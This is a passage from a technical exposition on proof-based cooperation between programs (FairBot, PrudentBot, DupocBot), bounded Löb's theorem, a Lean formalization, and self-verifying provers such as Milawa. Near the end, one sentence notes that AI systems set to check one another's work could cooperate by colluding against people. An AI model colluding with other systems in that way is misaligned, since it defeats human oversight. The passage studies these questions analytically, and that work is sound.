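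It is less obvious what FairBot does against itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both to find nothing and defect. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Then:

1. PA ⊢ □p → p, because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. PA ⊢ p, by Löb's theorem.

The proof each copy needs therefore exists, and both cooperate. Löb's theorem stopped the reactor controller from approving its child because the controller needed □φ → φ for sentences it could not prove. FairBot's rule makes □p → p true, so here the theorem provides the proof.

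The argument does not need identical programs. Suppose that Alice and Bob have each written a FairBot. Let A be "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's":

1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B, by the two programs' rules.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

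Alice and Bob can use different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots can cooperate even if their theories are incompatible, for example if one adds "PA is consistent" to PA and the other adds "PA is inconsistent". The second FairBot has a false axiom, though, so other opponents could exploit it.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same logic to show that two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. They get 2 each, and a player who switched to another program could get 3 only by exploiting a FairBot.

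There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when a proof does *not* exist, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any particular sentence has no proof. The result depends on this asymmetry. If two agents instead cooperate unless PA proves that their opponent defects, a proof of defection would lead to defection, so by Löb's theorem both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

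### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Many things behave the same way whatever we choose, and in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online announcement of the group's paper, LaVictoire points out that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

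PrudentBot corrects this with an extra test. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no other program can exploit it.

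The case where X is FairBot shows why PA is too weak for the DefectBot test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that this proof is missing, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can prove it because PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects.

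Barasz and colleagues prove that even a cleverer rule could not do without a third party such as DefectBot, at least for agents whose moves depend only on what PA can prove about their opponents' moves. Suppose that such an agent considers only how the opponent responds to the agent itself, and that PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's rule therefore gives the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

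### Calculating moves level by level

None of these outcomes requires anyone to search for a proof. Provability logic (GL, for Gödel and Löb) is a logic whose formulas contain only variables, the box and words such as "and", "or" and "not". Besides the ordinary laws for those words, it has two axioms, D2 and Löb's axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and a rule that puts a box in front of any theorem. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence made by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the converse also holds, so GL captures everything PA can prove in general about its own provability.

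A *modal agent* is one whose rule is a formula of GL about its opponent's moves, with every mention of a move inside a box. The formula can refer to the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler agents. Writing ⊥ for a contradiction, we have:

- FairBot cooperates with X if □(X cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot cooperates with X if □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

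The condition ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, so the last formula means that PA+1 has the required proof. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave alike.

The boxes prevent the agents' rules from going round in circles. If each of two agents simply did whatever the other did, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit their rules. With boxes, there is exactly one solution, and we can find it in a series of levels:

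1. At level 0, count every boxed claim as true.
2. At each higher level, count □φ as true if φ was true at *all* lower levels.
3. At every level, use these values to work out each agent's move, and stop when nothing changes from one level to the next.

The table shows four matches, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The move of the agent named first comes first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All later levels |
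|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 only because every boxed claim counts as true there. From level 1 on, it defects because DefectBot defected at level 0. Two FairBots cooperate at every level because neither has defected at any lower level.

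In the match with PrudentBot, the DefectBot test requires "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" to be true at all lower levels. At level 0, □⊥ counts as true, so PA counts as inconsistent and the requirement holds automatically. From level 1 onwards, FairBot defects against DefectBot, as the second row shows, so PrudentBot keeps cooperating. If the test used PA instead of PA+1, the phrase "if PA is consistent" would be missing, and FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at level 0 would make the test fail. This weaker PrudentBot would defect against FairBot from level 1, and FairBot would defect in return from level 2. The weaker PrudentBot would also defect against itself.

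The levels correspond to increasingly strong theories. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If a move stays the same from level n onwards, PA+n proves that the agent makes that move. PA alone proves that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. Since the axioms of all these theories are true, the agents really do make the moves in the final row.

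### How fast is the calculation?

Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the variables, because a theorem has to hold whatever sentences replace them.

A match between modal agents has no variables left, since each agent's rule determines its moves. Suppose the formulas for the match, and for any side matches with simpler agents, contain N boxes in total. As the levels rise, a boxed claim can change from true to false but never back. If no box changes between one level and the next, nothing changes later. The moves therefore settle by level N at the latest, and each level takes one pass through the formulas. For formulas of total length L, the whole calculation takes at most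 roughly L² steps. The number of side matches is at most the square of the number of agents involved, so the method runs in polynomial time.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that evaluates matches with this kind of semantics. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), the program is efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of agents. LaVictoire recalls that an earlier agent, Masquerade, had almost all the desired properties but did not cooperate with the original FairBot, and that the group found a better one only after it had the program. On the four-grade scale, predicting modal agents is feasible, and people have done it on ordinary computers.

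Software can check the theory of modal agents as well as their moves. A. M. Berns's library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) contains a version of these agents written in Lean, a proof-checking program. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library uses unbounded provability and has no evaluator for running the agents.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation that does not use Löb's theorem. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Payor's lemma, in the form that Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gives, is:

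If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", because it means that if the group provably cooperates, it really does. The lemma then covers groups whose members all cooperate if the group is provably trustworthy. Its proof is as follows:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), since x is true in any case if x is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
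4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* compares these six lines with about 18 for a proof that has to establish Löb's theorem first. The shorter proof also does not need D3 or Löb's self-referential sentence Ψ. The lemma does not produce a new kind of agent, at least when the box means provability in PA. *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, because Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x.

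The shorter proof could matter more for agents that reason with probabilities. Suppose □φ means "φ has a probability above 90%". D2 then fails, because if φ and φ → ψ each have a probability of 91%, ψ may have a probability of only 82%. But line 2 needs only a weaker rule, that if y follows from x, then y is at least as probable as x. If a theory can prove this about its own probabilities and is certain of its theorems, the six-line proof still works. The group's members would then cooperate based on high confidence instead of proof, and would have to accept some risk of being exploited.

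### What the method leaves out

The evaluator has to be given formulas, whereas FairBot is supposed to read any source code, and no program can do what FairBot's definition requires. For any sentence φ, let X be an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves φ. If PA's theorems are true, FairBot cooperates with X exactly when φ is a theorem. A program that could always compute FairBot's move could therefore decide which sentences PA proves, and no program can do that. Against arbitrary opponents, FairBot's move is only limit-computable, since a program can answer "defect" and switch to "cooperate" if it finds a proof. So a tournament can be run if everyone submits formulas, but not if FairBots have to read ordinary code.

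Even among modal agents, there is no best one. TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards behaviour that a sensible agent avoids. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues also describe a family of agents that act like DefectBot up to level K and only then act like FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with these agents if K is large enough, although the paper does not give a full proof of this.

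A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement worried that an agent following such rules would defect against any sufficiently smarter agent. The reply was that a smarter agent can make its response to a particular opponent easy to prove, even if the rest of its behaviour is hard to analyse. This works when the smarter agent wants the other to understand it. Barasz and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real agents, and stress that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. Their agents also give no guidance for games where the players have to agree on one of several good outcomes.

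There are two obvious ways to get programs that can run on ordinary code. One is simulation, and Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent with its own code as the input and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, they make a chain of about 100 calls on average before one call cooperates immediately, and the earlier calls then copy it. A drawback is that the program cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the logical approach and easier to understand.

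The other way is to limit the length of the proofs that FairBot looks for. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* objects that the 2014 agents are not algorithms, and explains why a limit may change the result. A FairBot that considers only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols ignores any longer proof that its opponent cooperates. Its rule then guarantees only that a *short* proof of p would make p true, but the ordinary version of Löb's theorem requires that a proof of any length would make p true.

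## Does Löb's theorem hold when proofs must be short?

According to MIRI, some readers of the work on modal agents objected to its infinitary methods and worried that some results would not carry over to finite computations. Barasz and colleagues had written in 2014 that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known among logicians, and that with the right parameters all their theorems would hold for programs that limit their search for proofs.

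In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls being less sure. Several people had told him they expected limited FairBots to cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and suspected that nobody had written one up because the claim might be false. The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied how long a theory's proofs about its own consistency must be. Critch could not apply those results directly, because a limited FairBot searches for a proof of a sentence that itself mentions the limit, so he had to prove a new theorem.

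### Bounded Löb's theorem

The limited FairBot is now called DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of at most k symbols, cooperates if one proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the theory's axioms are true, no opponent can exploit DupocBot(k), whatever k is.

Let p(k) be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. So □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k, and PA can prove this as one general statement. Critch (2016) shows that such a statement is enough:

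If T ⊢ "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", then for some number k̂, T ⊢ "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

The theorem is about a family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3), … with a limit on proof length that grows along the family. The corresponding claim for a single sentence φ and a fixed limit of, say, 1,000 symbols is false. Let φ be 0 = S0. If T is consistent, it can prove, by checking every proof of up to 1,000 symbols, that none of them ends in φ. T therefore proves "if φ has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then φ", because it refutes the first half, but it does not prove φ.

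Critch also needs T to be reasonably efficient. He assumes that T can express every computable function, that it can write the number k with about log k symbols, as decimal notation does, and that it can abbreviate long expressions. Finally, T must be able to check proofs efficiently, which means that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, T can prove in at most c × ℓ symbols that such a proof exists, where c is a fixed constant.

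The proof follows the eleven lines of the ordinary theorem but counts symbols on the way. Let m be the square root of k, rounded down. The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with a variable, so there is a formula Ψ(k) equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then p(k)". Then:

1. T ⊢ for every k, Ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘΨ(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Suppose that Ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols. Since checking is cheap, T can prove □ₘΨ(k) with at most c × m symbols. Together with line 1, this gives a proof of p(k) with about (c + 1) × m symbols, plus some multiple of log k for writing the number k. As m is only √k, the total is below k once k is large.
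3. T can carry out step 2 itself, so T ⊢ for all large k, □ₘΨ(k) → □ₖp(k).
4. By the assumption of the theorem, T ⊢ for all large k, □ₘΨ(k) → p(k). By line 1, this is Ψ(k).
5. Step 4 yields a single proof that covers all large k. To get Ψ(k) for one particular k, T only has to insert that number, which adds about log k symbols. The result is shorter than √k symbols when k is large, and T can verify this too. So T ⊢ for all large k, □ₘΨ(k).
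6. T ⊢ for all large k, p(k), from steps 4 and 5.

Step 6 again gives a single proof that covers all large k. Substituting a particular k into it adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the proof of p(k) has far fewer than k symbols, and so both copies of DupocBot(k) find it and cooperate.

The square root grows faster than Critch's theorem requires. The theorem allows a limit of f(k) symbols instead of k, for any computable function f that grows fast enough. If checking takes as little work as Critch assumes, f(k) only has to grow faster than every fixed multiple of log k. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), presents the theorem as a result about any proof system with bounded resources, such as software that verifies other software.

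Two DupocBots cooperate, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, reports that most computer science graduate students guess they defect, even after a few minutes of discussion. Many of the students expect the search to fail like a program that keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. This doesn't happen because DupocBot never runs its opponent. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and step 6 shows that a short one exists.

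The two programs can also have different limits, i and j, if each gets a small extra allowance for the length of its opponent's code. Critch reports that they then cooperate whenever i and j are both above some threshold. The allowance is needed because a program limited to a million symbols could not otherwise write out the statement it has to prove if its opponent's limit were a number with two million digits.

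He does not calculate the threshold, and it could be very large. Duclaux and colleagues replace the assumption that proofs are easy to check with a theorem for one particular system, in which the work needed to check a proof of ℓ symbols is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. Even if we ignore constants and suppose that the argument only has to check a proof of log₂ k symbols, the bound is (log₂ k)¹⁶, which is larger than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The work actually needed may be much less, since any polynomial bound was enough for their purpose.

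### Stevens's objection

Patrick Stevens thought Critch's theorem might well be true but doubted that it applied to real programs. PA's axioms describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit larger structures containing non-standard numbers, each greater than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, points out that an agent reasoning in PA cannot tell which of these structures it is working in, so the threshold k̂ and the number that encodes the proof might both be non-standard.

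His example is a chain of sentences that starts from an axiom, with each sentence implying the next. For an ordinary number K, anyone can write out the proof of the Kth sentence. For a non-standard K, the structure contains a number that qualifies within it as a proof of the Kth sentence, but from outside this proof is infinitely long. If the FairBots' proof were like that, no computer could find it, and in practice the FairBots would not cooperate.

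Critch posted a revised version a month later. It does not mention Stevens, but its statement of the theorem excludes the problem, as did the statement that Stevens quoted. The words "for some number k̂" are a claim in ordinary mathematics about an ordinary number, not part of what T has to prove, and T's theorem contains that number written out in digits. Steps 4 and 6 above likewise produce actual proofs of finite length. Duclaux and colleagues state both points explicitly in their version of the theorem. The threshold is an ordinary whole number, and above it a proof of at most k symbols actually exists.

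The objection would apply if T proved only the sentence "there is a threshold" and could prove false sentences. Herreshoff's theory U₀, which proves that set theory is inconsistent, is of this kind. If all of a theory's theorems are true of the ordinary numbers, any number it proves to exist is an ordinary number. But the threshold could still be too large for any computer, so Stevens was right that the theorem does not ensure that a FairBot anyone could run will cooperate.

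### Proving that a search has failed

In 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper's preprint page saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. But Critch's theorem, which had already appeared in a journal, was a bounded analogue of the FairBot result. The result for PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, had still not been proved in bounded form.

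To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot will not find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If proofs can be any length, PrudentBot can use the stronger theory PA+1 for this. If both programs are limited to proofs of at most k symbols, PrudentBot needs a proof within that limit that no proof within the limit shows DefectBot cooperating. T can prove this by checking every text of up to k symbols, but the resulting proof is exponentially long in k.

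Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that there isn't always a shorter proof. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let A be the sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot".

1. If A had a proof of at most k symbols, AntiBot would find it and cooperate. A would then be a false theorem, which is impossible if T's axioms are true.
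2. So A has no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. A is therefore true, but every proof of it has more than k symbols.

A is similar to Gödel's sentence, but concerns only proofs within a length limit. A proof that AntiBot's search fails would need only a few more symbols to prove A, so it must be about as long as the search limit or longer.

PrudentBot's case is different from AntiBot's because T can easily refute the sentence for which FairBot searches, "DefectBot cooperates". Its difficulty is equivalent to one about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", and suppose that T has a short refutation of a sentence φ:

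- A proof of φ with k symbols, followed by the refutation, would be a contradiction with slightly more than k symbols. So if T has proved Con(n) for an n slightly above k, it can conclude that the search for φ fails.
- Everything follows from a contradiction, so a contradiction with slightly fewer than k symbols would give a proof of φ with at most k. So if T has proved that the search for φ fails, it can conclude Con(n) for an n slightly below k.

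PrudentBot can therefore work within its limit of k symbols only if T can prove Con(k), or something very close to it, in about k symbols. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove the single statement that Con(n) holds for all n. If it could, substituting a particular n would give a proof of Con(n) in about log n symbols. T can still prove Con(n) for each n separately by going through all the texts. The question is how much shorter the proof can be.

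Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pudlák, in a 1986 paper, showed that any proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. AntiBot helps to explain why. Suppose A had a proof of at most k symbols. T could check that proof and conclude that AntiBot cooperates. The check would take at most k¹⁶ symbols, if we use the bound for Duclaux and colleagues' system and ignore constants. But the proof shows that AntiBot defects, so T would have a contradiction of roughly k¹⁶ symbols. This argument can be carried out in T, so T has a short derivation of A from Con(n) with n ≈ k¹⁶. Since A has no proof of k symbols or fewer, any proof of Con(n) must have at least about k symbols, which is the sixteenth root of n. If checking took fewer symbols, this bound would be higher. Under Critch's assumption that checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes at most c × ℓ symbols, a proof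 of Con(n) would need at least some fixed fraction of n symbols.

Pudlák also proved an upper bound: PA and similar theories can prove that they contain no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, and the length of this argument is at most about a fixed power of n. In outline, a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all its sentences. It can then show, in polynomially many symbols, that every line in such a proof is true and that a contradiction is not.

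PrudentBot's problem lies between these bounds. There is a proof that FairBot's search fails, and it is far shorter than the list of all texts, so a program whose limit is sufficiently larger than its opponent's could find it. If the two limits are the same, whether the proof fits depends on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues do not know of an answer.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

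DupocBot's counterpart, CupodBot(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* proves that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, again by bounded Löb's theorem. The paper left open what happens when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k). If the proof system is sound, DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, but the other three outcomes seem possible.

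Critch worked with any theory that satisfies his assumptions, while Duclaux and colleagues fully specify a single system, S. S is PA plus two symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, with every symbol counted equally.

Because S treats the two actions alike, exchanging their symbols throughout a proof gives another correct proof of the same length. So a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does. However, an arithmetical sentence refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the action symbols does not change that number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to a program by an expression that contains both action symbols and calculates the code number from them. When the symbols are exchanged, the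 expression refers to the mirror-image program.

The match can now be decided in a few lines:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". CupodBot looks for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". These sentences are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and S proves no false sentences.
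3. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, and showing it doesn't require Löb's theorem. CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, so the sentence DupocBot tries to prove is true. S can prove that sentence, but only with a proof longer than k symbols.

The argument depends on the exact symmetry of S. If cooperation had a slightly longer name than defection, a proof could fit within the length limit while its mirror image exceeded it, and the first step would fail. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim to have solved the problem only for their own system. To predict such a match in another proof system, a programmer would have to know how that system writes its proofs.

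### A corrected example and the open cases

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, which states that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect". When k is large, it defects against everyone, even though its rule seems to punish only opponents who would take advantage of cooperation. Let p be "DIMCID defects against X" and q be "X defects against DIMCID". The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "p or q".

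1. p holds exactly when "p or q" has a proof of at most k symbols, by DIMCID's rule.
2. A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with a few more symbols.
3. So if p has a proof slightly shorter than k symbols, p is true. S can prove this for all k.
4. By bounded Löb's theorem, p is true for all large k.

The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect". In logic, this is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of that sentence. Critch reported a similar result in 2016 for IndignationBot, which defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. The correction also settles the match between DIMCID and DupocBot, which the 2022 paper left open. DIMCID defects, so DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

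The answer for PrudentBot depends on the unsolved question about Con(n). Duclaux and colleagues define a version with the same limit k for both tests and work out its moves for all large k. The table compares these moves with those that Barasz and colleagues found for unlimited proofs. PrudentBot's move comes first, and DupocBot appears in place of FairBot.

| PrudentBot against | Unlimited proofs | Limit k, if proofs of failure are too long | Limit k, if proofs of failure fit |
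|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot or DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |

The 2014 claim that all the theorems would hold for limited programs is therefore still unproved for PrudentBot's most important property, its cooperation with FairBot and itself, at least when all the programs share one limit. The fast level-by-level calculation for modal agents gives their moves when proofs can be any length, and it may give the wrong moves when proof length is limited.

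In another open case, the outcome may depend on how the programmer writes a rule. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with DupocBot at every k, but only because its search fails, so DupocBot may be unable to prove within its own limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates. In that case, DupocBot defects. If CupodTrollBot compared the two codes symbol by symbol instead, it would still cooperate with DupocBot, and a short calculation would prove it. A programmer who wants other programs to cooperate with theirs should therefore avoid making its cooperation depend on an unsuccessful search.

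In a third case, CupodBot plays CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, you cooperate". The 2022 paper narrowed this match to three outcomes, and all three remain possible. Duclaux and colleagues show which proofs would have to fit within the limit for each outcome. They also show that each of these proofs would settle the question about Con(n).

The main collection of twelve programs gives 78 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 and reduce the other nine to this question. To see how much the undetermined outcomes matter, they took eight of the programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and some that simulate their opponents, and calculated what happens when more successful programs become more common in a population. They first assumed that proofs of failure never fit within the limit. All 1,000 random starting populations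 then reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption, 959 reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the calculation ended.

So the general tendency towards cooperation does not depend on the open question, at least among these eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues do not think this tendency is always good. If people have AI systems check one another's work, the systems can cooperate by colluding against the people.

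### The Lean proof and the cost of a search

It is easy to miscount symbols by hand, and the mistake about DIMCID suggests that arguments about these programs are easy to get wrong in general. Duclaux and colleagues therefore used Lean to prove every outcome or, in the open cases, exactly how the outcome depends on the missing fact. The Lean code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the human researchers chose the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, applies the same checks whether a human or an AI wrote the proof.

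About 96,000 of the lines establish only that S can prove, with a proof of polynomial length, that a given proof exists. Critch had assumed a stronger form of this step. To trust the results, a reader need not read these lines but does have to trust Lean and the logic library the work builds on. The reader also has to check ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, because Lean cannot check whether a definition captures what its author intended.

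The Lean proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. The critic of 2013 might have objected to the use of choice, but it doesn't make the outcomes uncomputable. For any given k, there are finitely many possible proofs, so a program can determine what DupocBot(k) does by trying them all.

On the four-grade scale, these programs are computable but not feasible, and Duclaux and colleagues describe the searches as computationally impractical. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives more than 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 symbols. A limit of 100 would be far too low, because a proof in S is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to describe both programs. Duclaux and colleagues established how the programs behave by proving theorems about them, without running them.

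The order of the search does not affect the outcome, so a programmer could speed up a match between two DupocBots by putting the known proof, which is quick to check, first in the list. This helps only when DupocBot is going to cooperate and somebody already has a proof for that opponent. Before it can defect, DupocBot has to rule out every possible proof of up to k symbols.

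## How far have proof assistants turned self-reference into working software?

Mathematicians and engineers use proof assistants every day to check proofs. Some of these programs also face a small version of the tiling problem. When a user wants the proof assistant to accept results from a new, faster reasoning procedure, the existing program needs a justification for relying on that procedure.

### Does a prover need to trust new rules?

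Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, compared several ways of extending a prover. Its developers can add any rule that looks correct, but in his experience such "obviously sound" additions often turn out to be unsound. With *computational reflection*, the user proves inside the existing prover that the new rule's code is correct before adding it. The alternative is to check every step, as in HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic (which can make general statements about sets and functions as well as numbers). When Harrison wrote, HOL had eight basic rules, and no other code could produce a theorem. Users can write procedures of any complexity, but each has to build its result from the basic rules, so a programming error can make a procedure fail but can't make it produce a false theorem.

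Suppose a user wants to show that two sums with the same thousand terms in different orders are equal. With reflection, she proves once that the order of the terms makes no difference, and afterwards the program only compares the two lists. Without reflection, the program has to rearrange one sum into the other by repeatedly applying the laws of addition. Harrison pointed out that a well-written procedure without reflection is slower only by a constant factor. He also tested binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing logical formulas, because he expected them to be difficult, and his step-by-step version was about 40 times slower than a direct one. Many other procedures spend most of their time searching, and a program that goes through millions of formulas to find a short proof has to check only that proof.

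He concluded that nobody had shown reflection to be necessary. Logicians can construct theorems whose shortest proofs are absurdly long, but he knew of none that users were likely to meet. The one major prover that had adopted reflection, NQTHM, made little use of it. Its users also proved an abstract function correct, while the prover ran compiled code that was supposed to match it. In the Lisp system that NQTHM first ran on, numbers that were too large wrapped around without warning, so its designers had to write a special addition function. Later experience was more favourable to reflection. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) say that a library for computational reflection played a key role in formally verifying the four-colour theorem.

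Löb's theorem limits reflection even when users want it only for speed. A reflection rule lets T infer φ from a proof of □φ. If a proof exists whenever T proves that one does, this rule adds no new theorems, because φ already has a proof. The rule is therefore safe to use, although T cannot prove the soundness schema. But if □ also covered proofs that use the new rule, T could prove □□φ → □φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem it would prove □φ, and the rule would give φ, even when φ is false. The designers of the prover Nuprl avoided this by assigning a numbered level to each use of the rule. A use at level 5 may rely only on a proof whose own uses are at level 4 or below, much as an agent with theory T₂ could approve only a child with T₁.

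### Milawa: replacing the checker

Jared Davis built a prover, Milawa, that can replace its own proof checker:

1. Checker A accepts only small, basic steps.
2. Davis writes a checker B that accepts larger steps. A checks a proof that every formula B accepts also has a proof that A accepts.
3. B takes over and checks a similar proof about a third checker, C, and so on.
4. The last checker is a full theorem prover, which can search for proofs itself.

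Davis used the finished prover to find the necessary proofs in advance. They contain about 13,000 theorems, take up 8 gigabytes, and took about 16 hours to check. This self-replacement has therefore run in practice, unlike any of the tiling agents in the earlier sections.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it because A has to prove only

□[B]φ → □[A]φ.

This sentence turns one kind of proof into another without removing the box. The process can be repeated for any number of generations without the theory getting weaker. However, no generation can prove more than A could, and A has not proved that its theorems are true. A reactor controller could use the same method to show that its child will act only on what the parent could have proved. To conclude that the child's actions will meet the goal, it would still need the soundness schema. Designers who already trust the parent's theory could have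 each controller approve its child by this weaker test. Every later controller's proofs would then be as reliable as the first one's, but no controller could prove that they are reliable.

Davis's dissertation made trust in the whole prover depend only on trust in its kernel, the small program at its core. The dissertation discussed the kernel informally and at some level assumed it was correct, according to ACL2's project page, *Milawa*. Myreen and Davis removed this assumption in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. Using the proof assistant HOL4, they proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 2,000 lines of Lisp follow that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about a system for running Lisp on x86 processors. The resulting theorem covers the machine code and states that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on this system.

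If Milawa is consistent, it cannot prove its own soundness, by Gödel's second theorem, so the proof had to come from a logic that can prove things Milawa's cannot. A reader now has to trust HOL4 and the proof's assumptions about how real processors behave.

### Fallenstein and Kumar: trusting a proof of safety

Fallenstein and Kumar had self-replacing systems in mind, and they wanted to get from "φ is provable" to φ itself. They distinguish *outer* HOL, in which they prove their theorems, from *inner* HOL, a copy of the logic that outer HOL describes as a mathematical object. For almost any sentence φ, their software proves in outer HOL that if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ. The proof has two parts:

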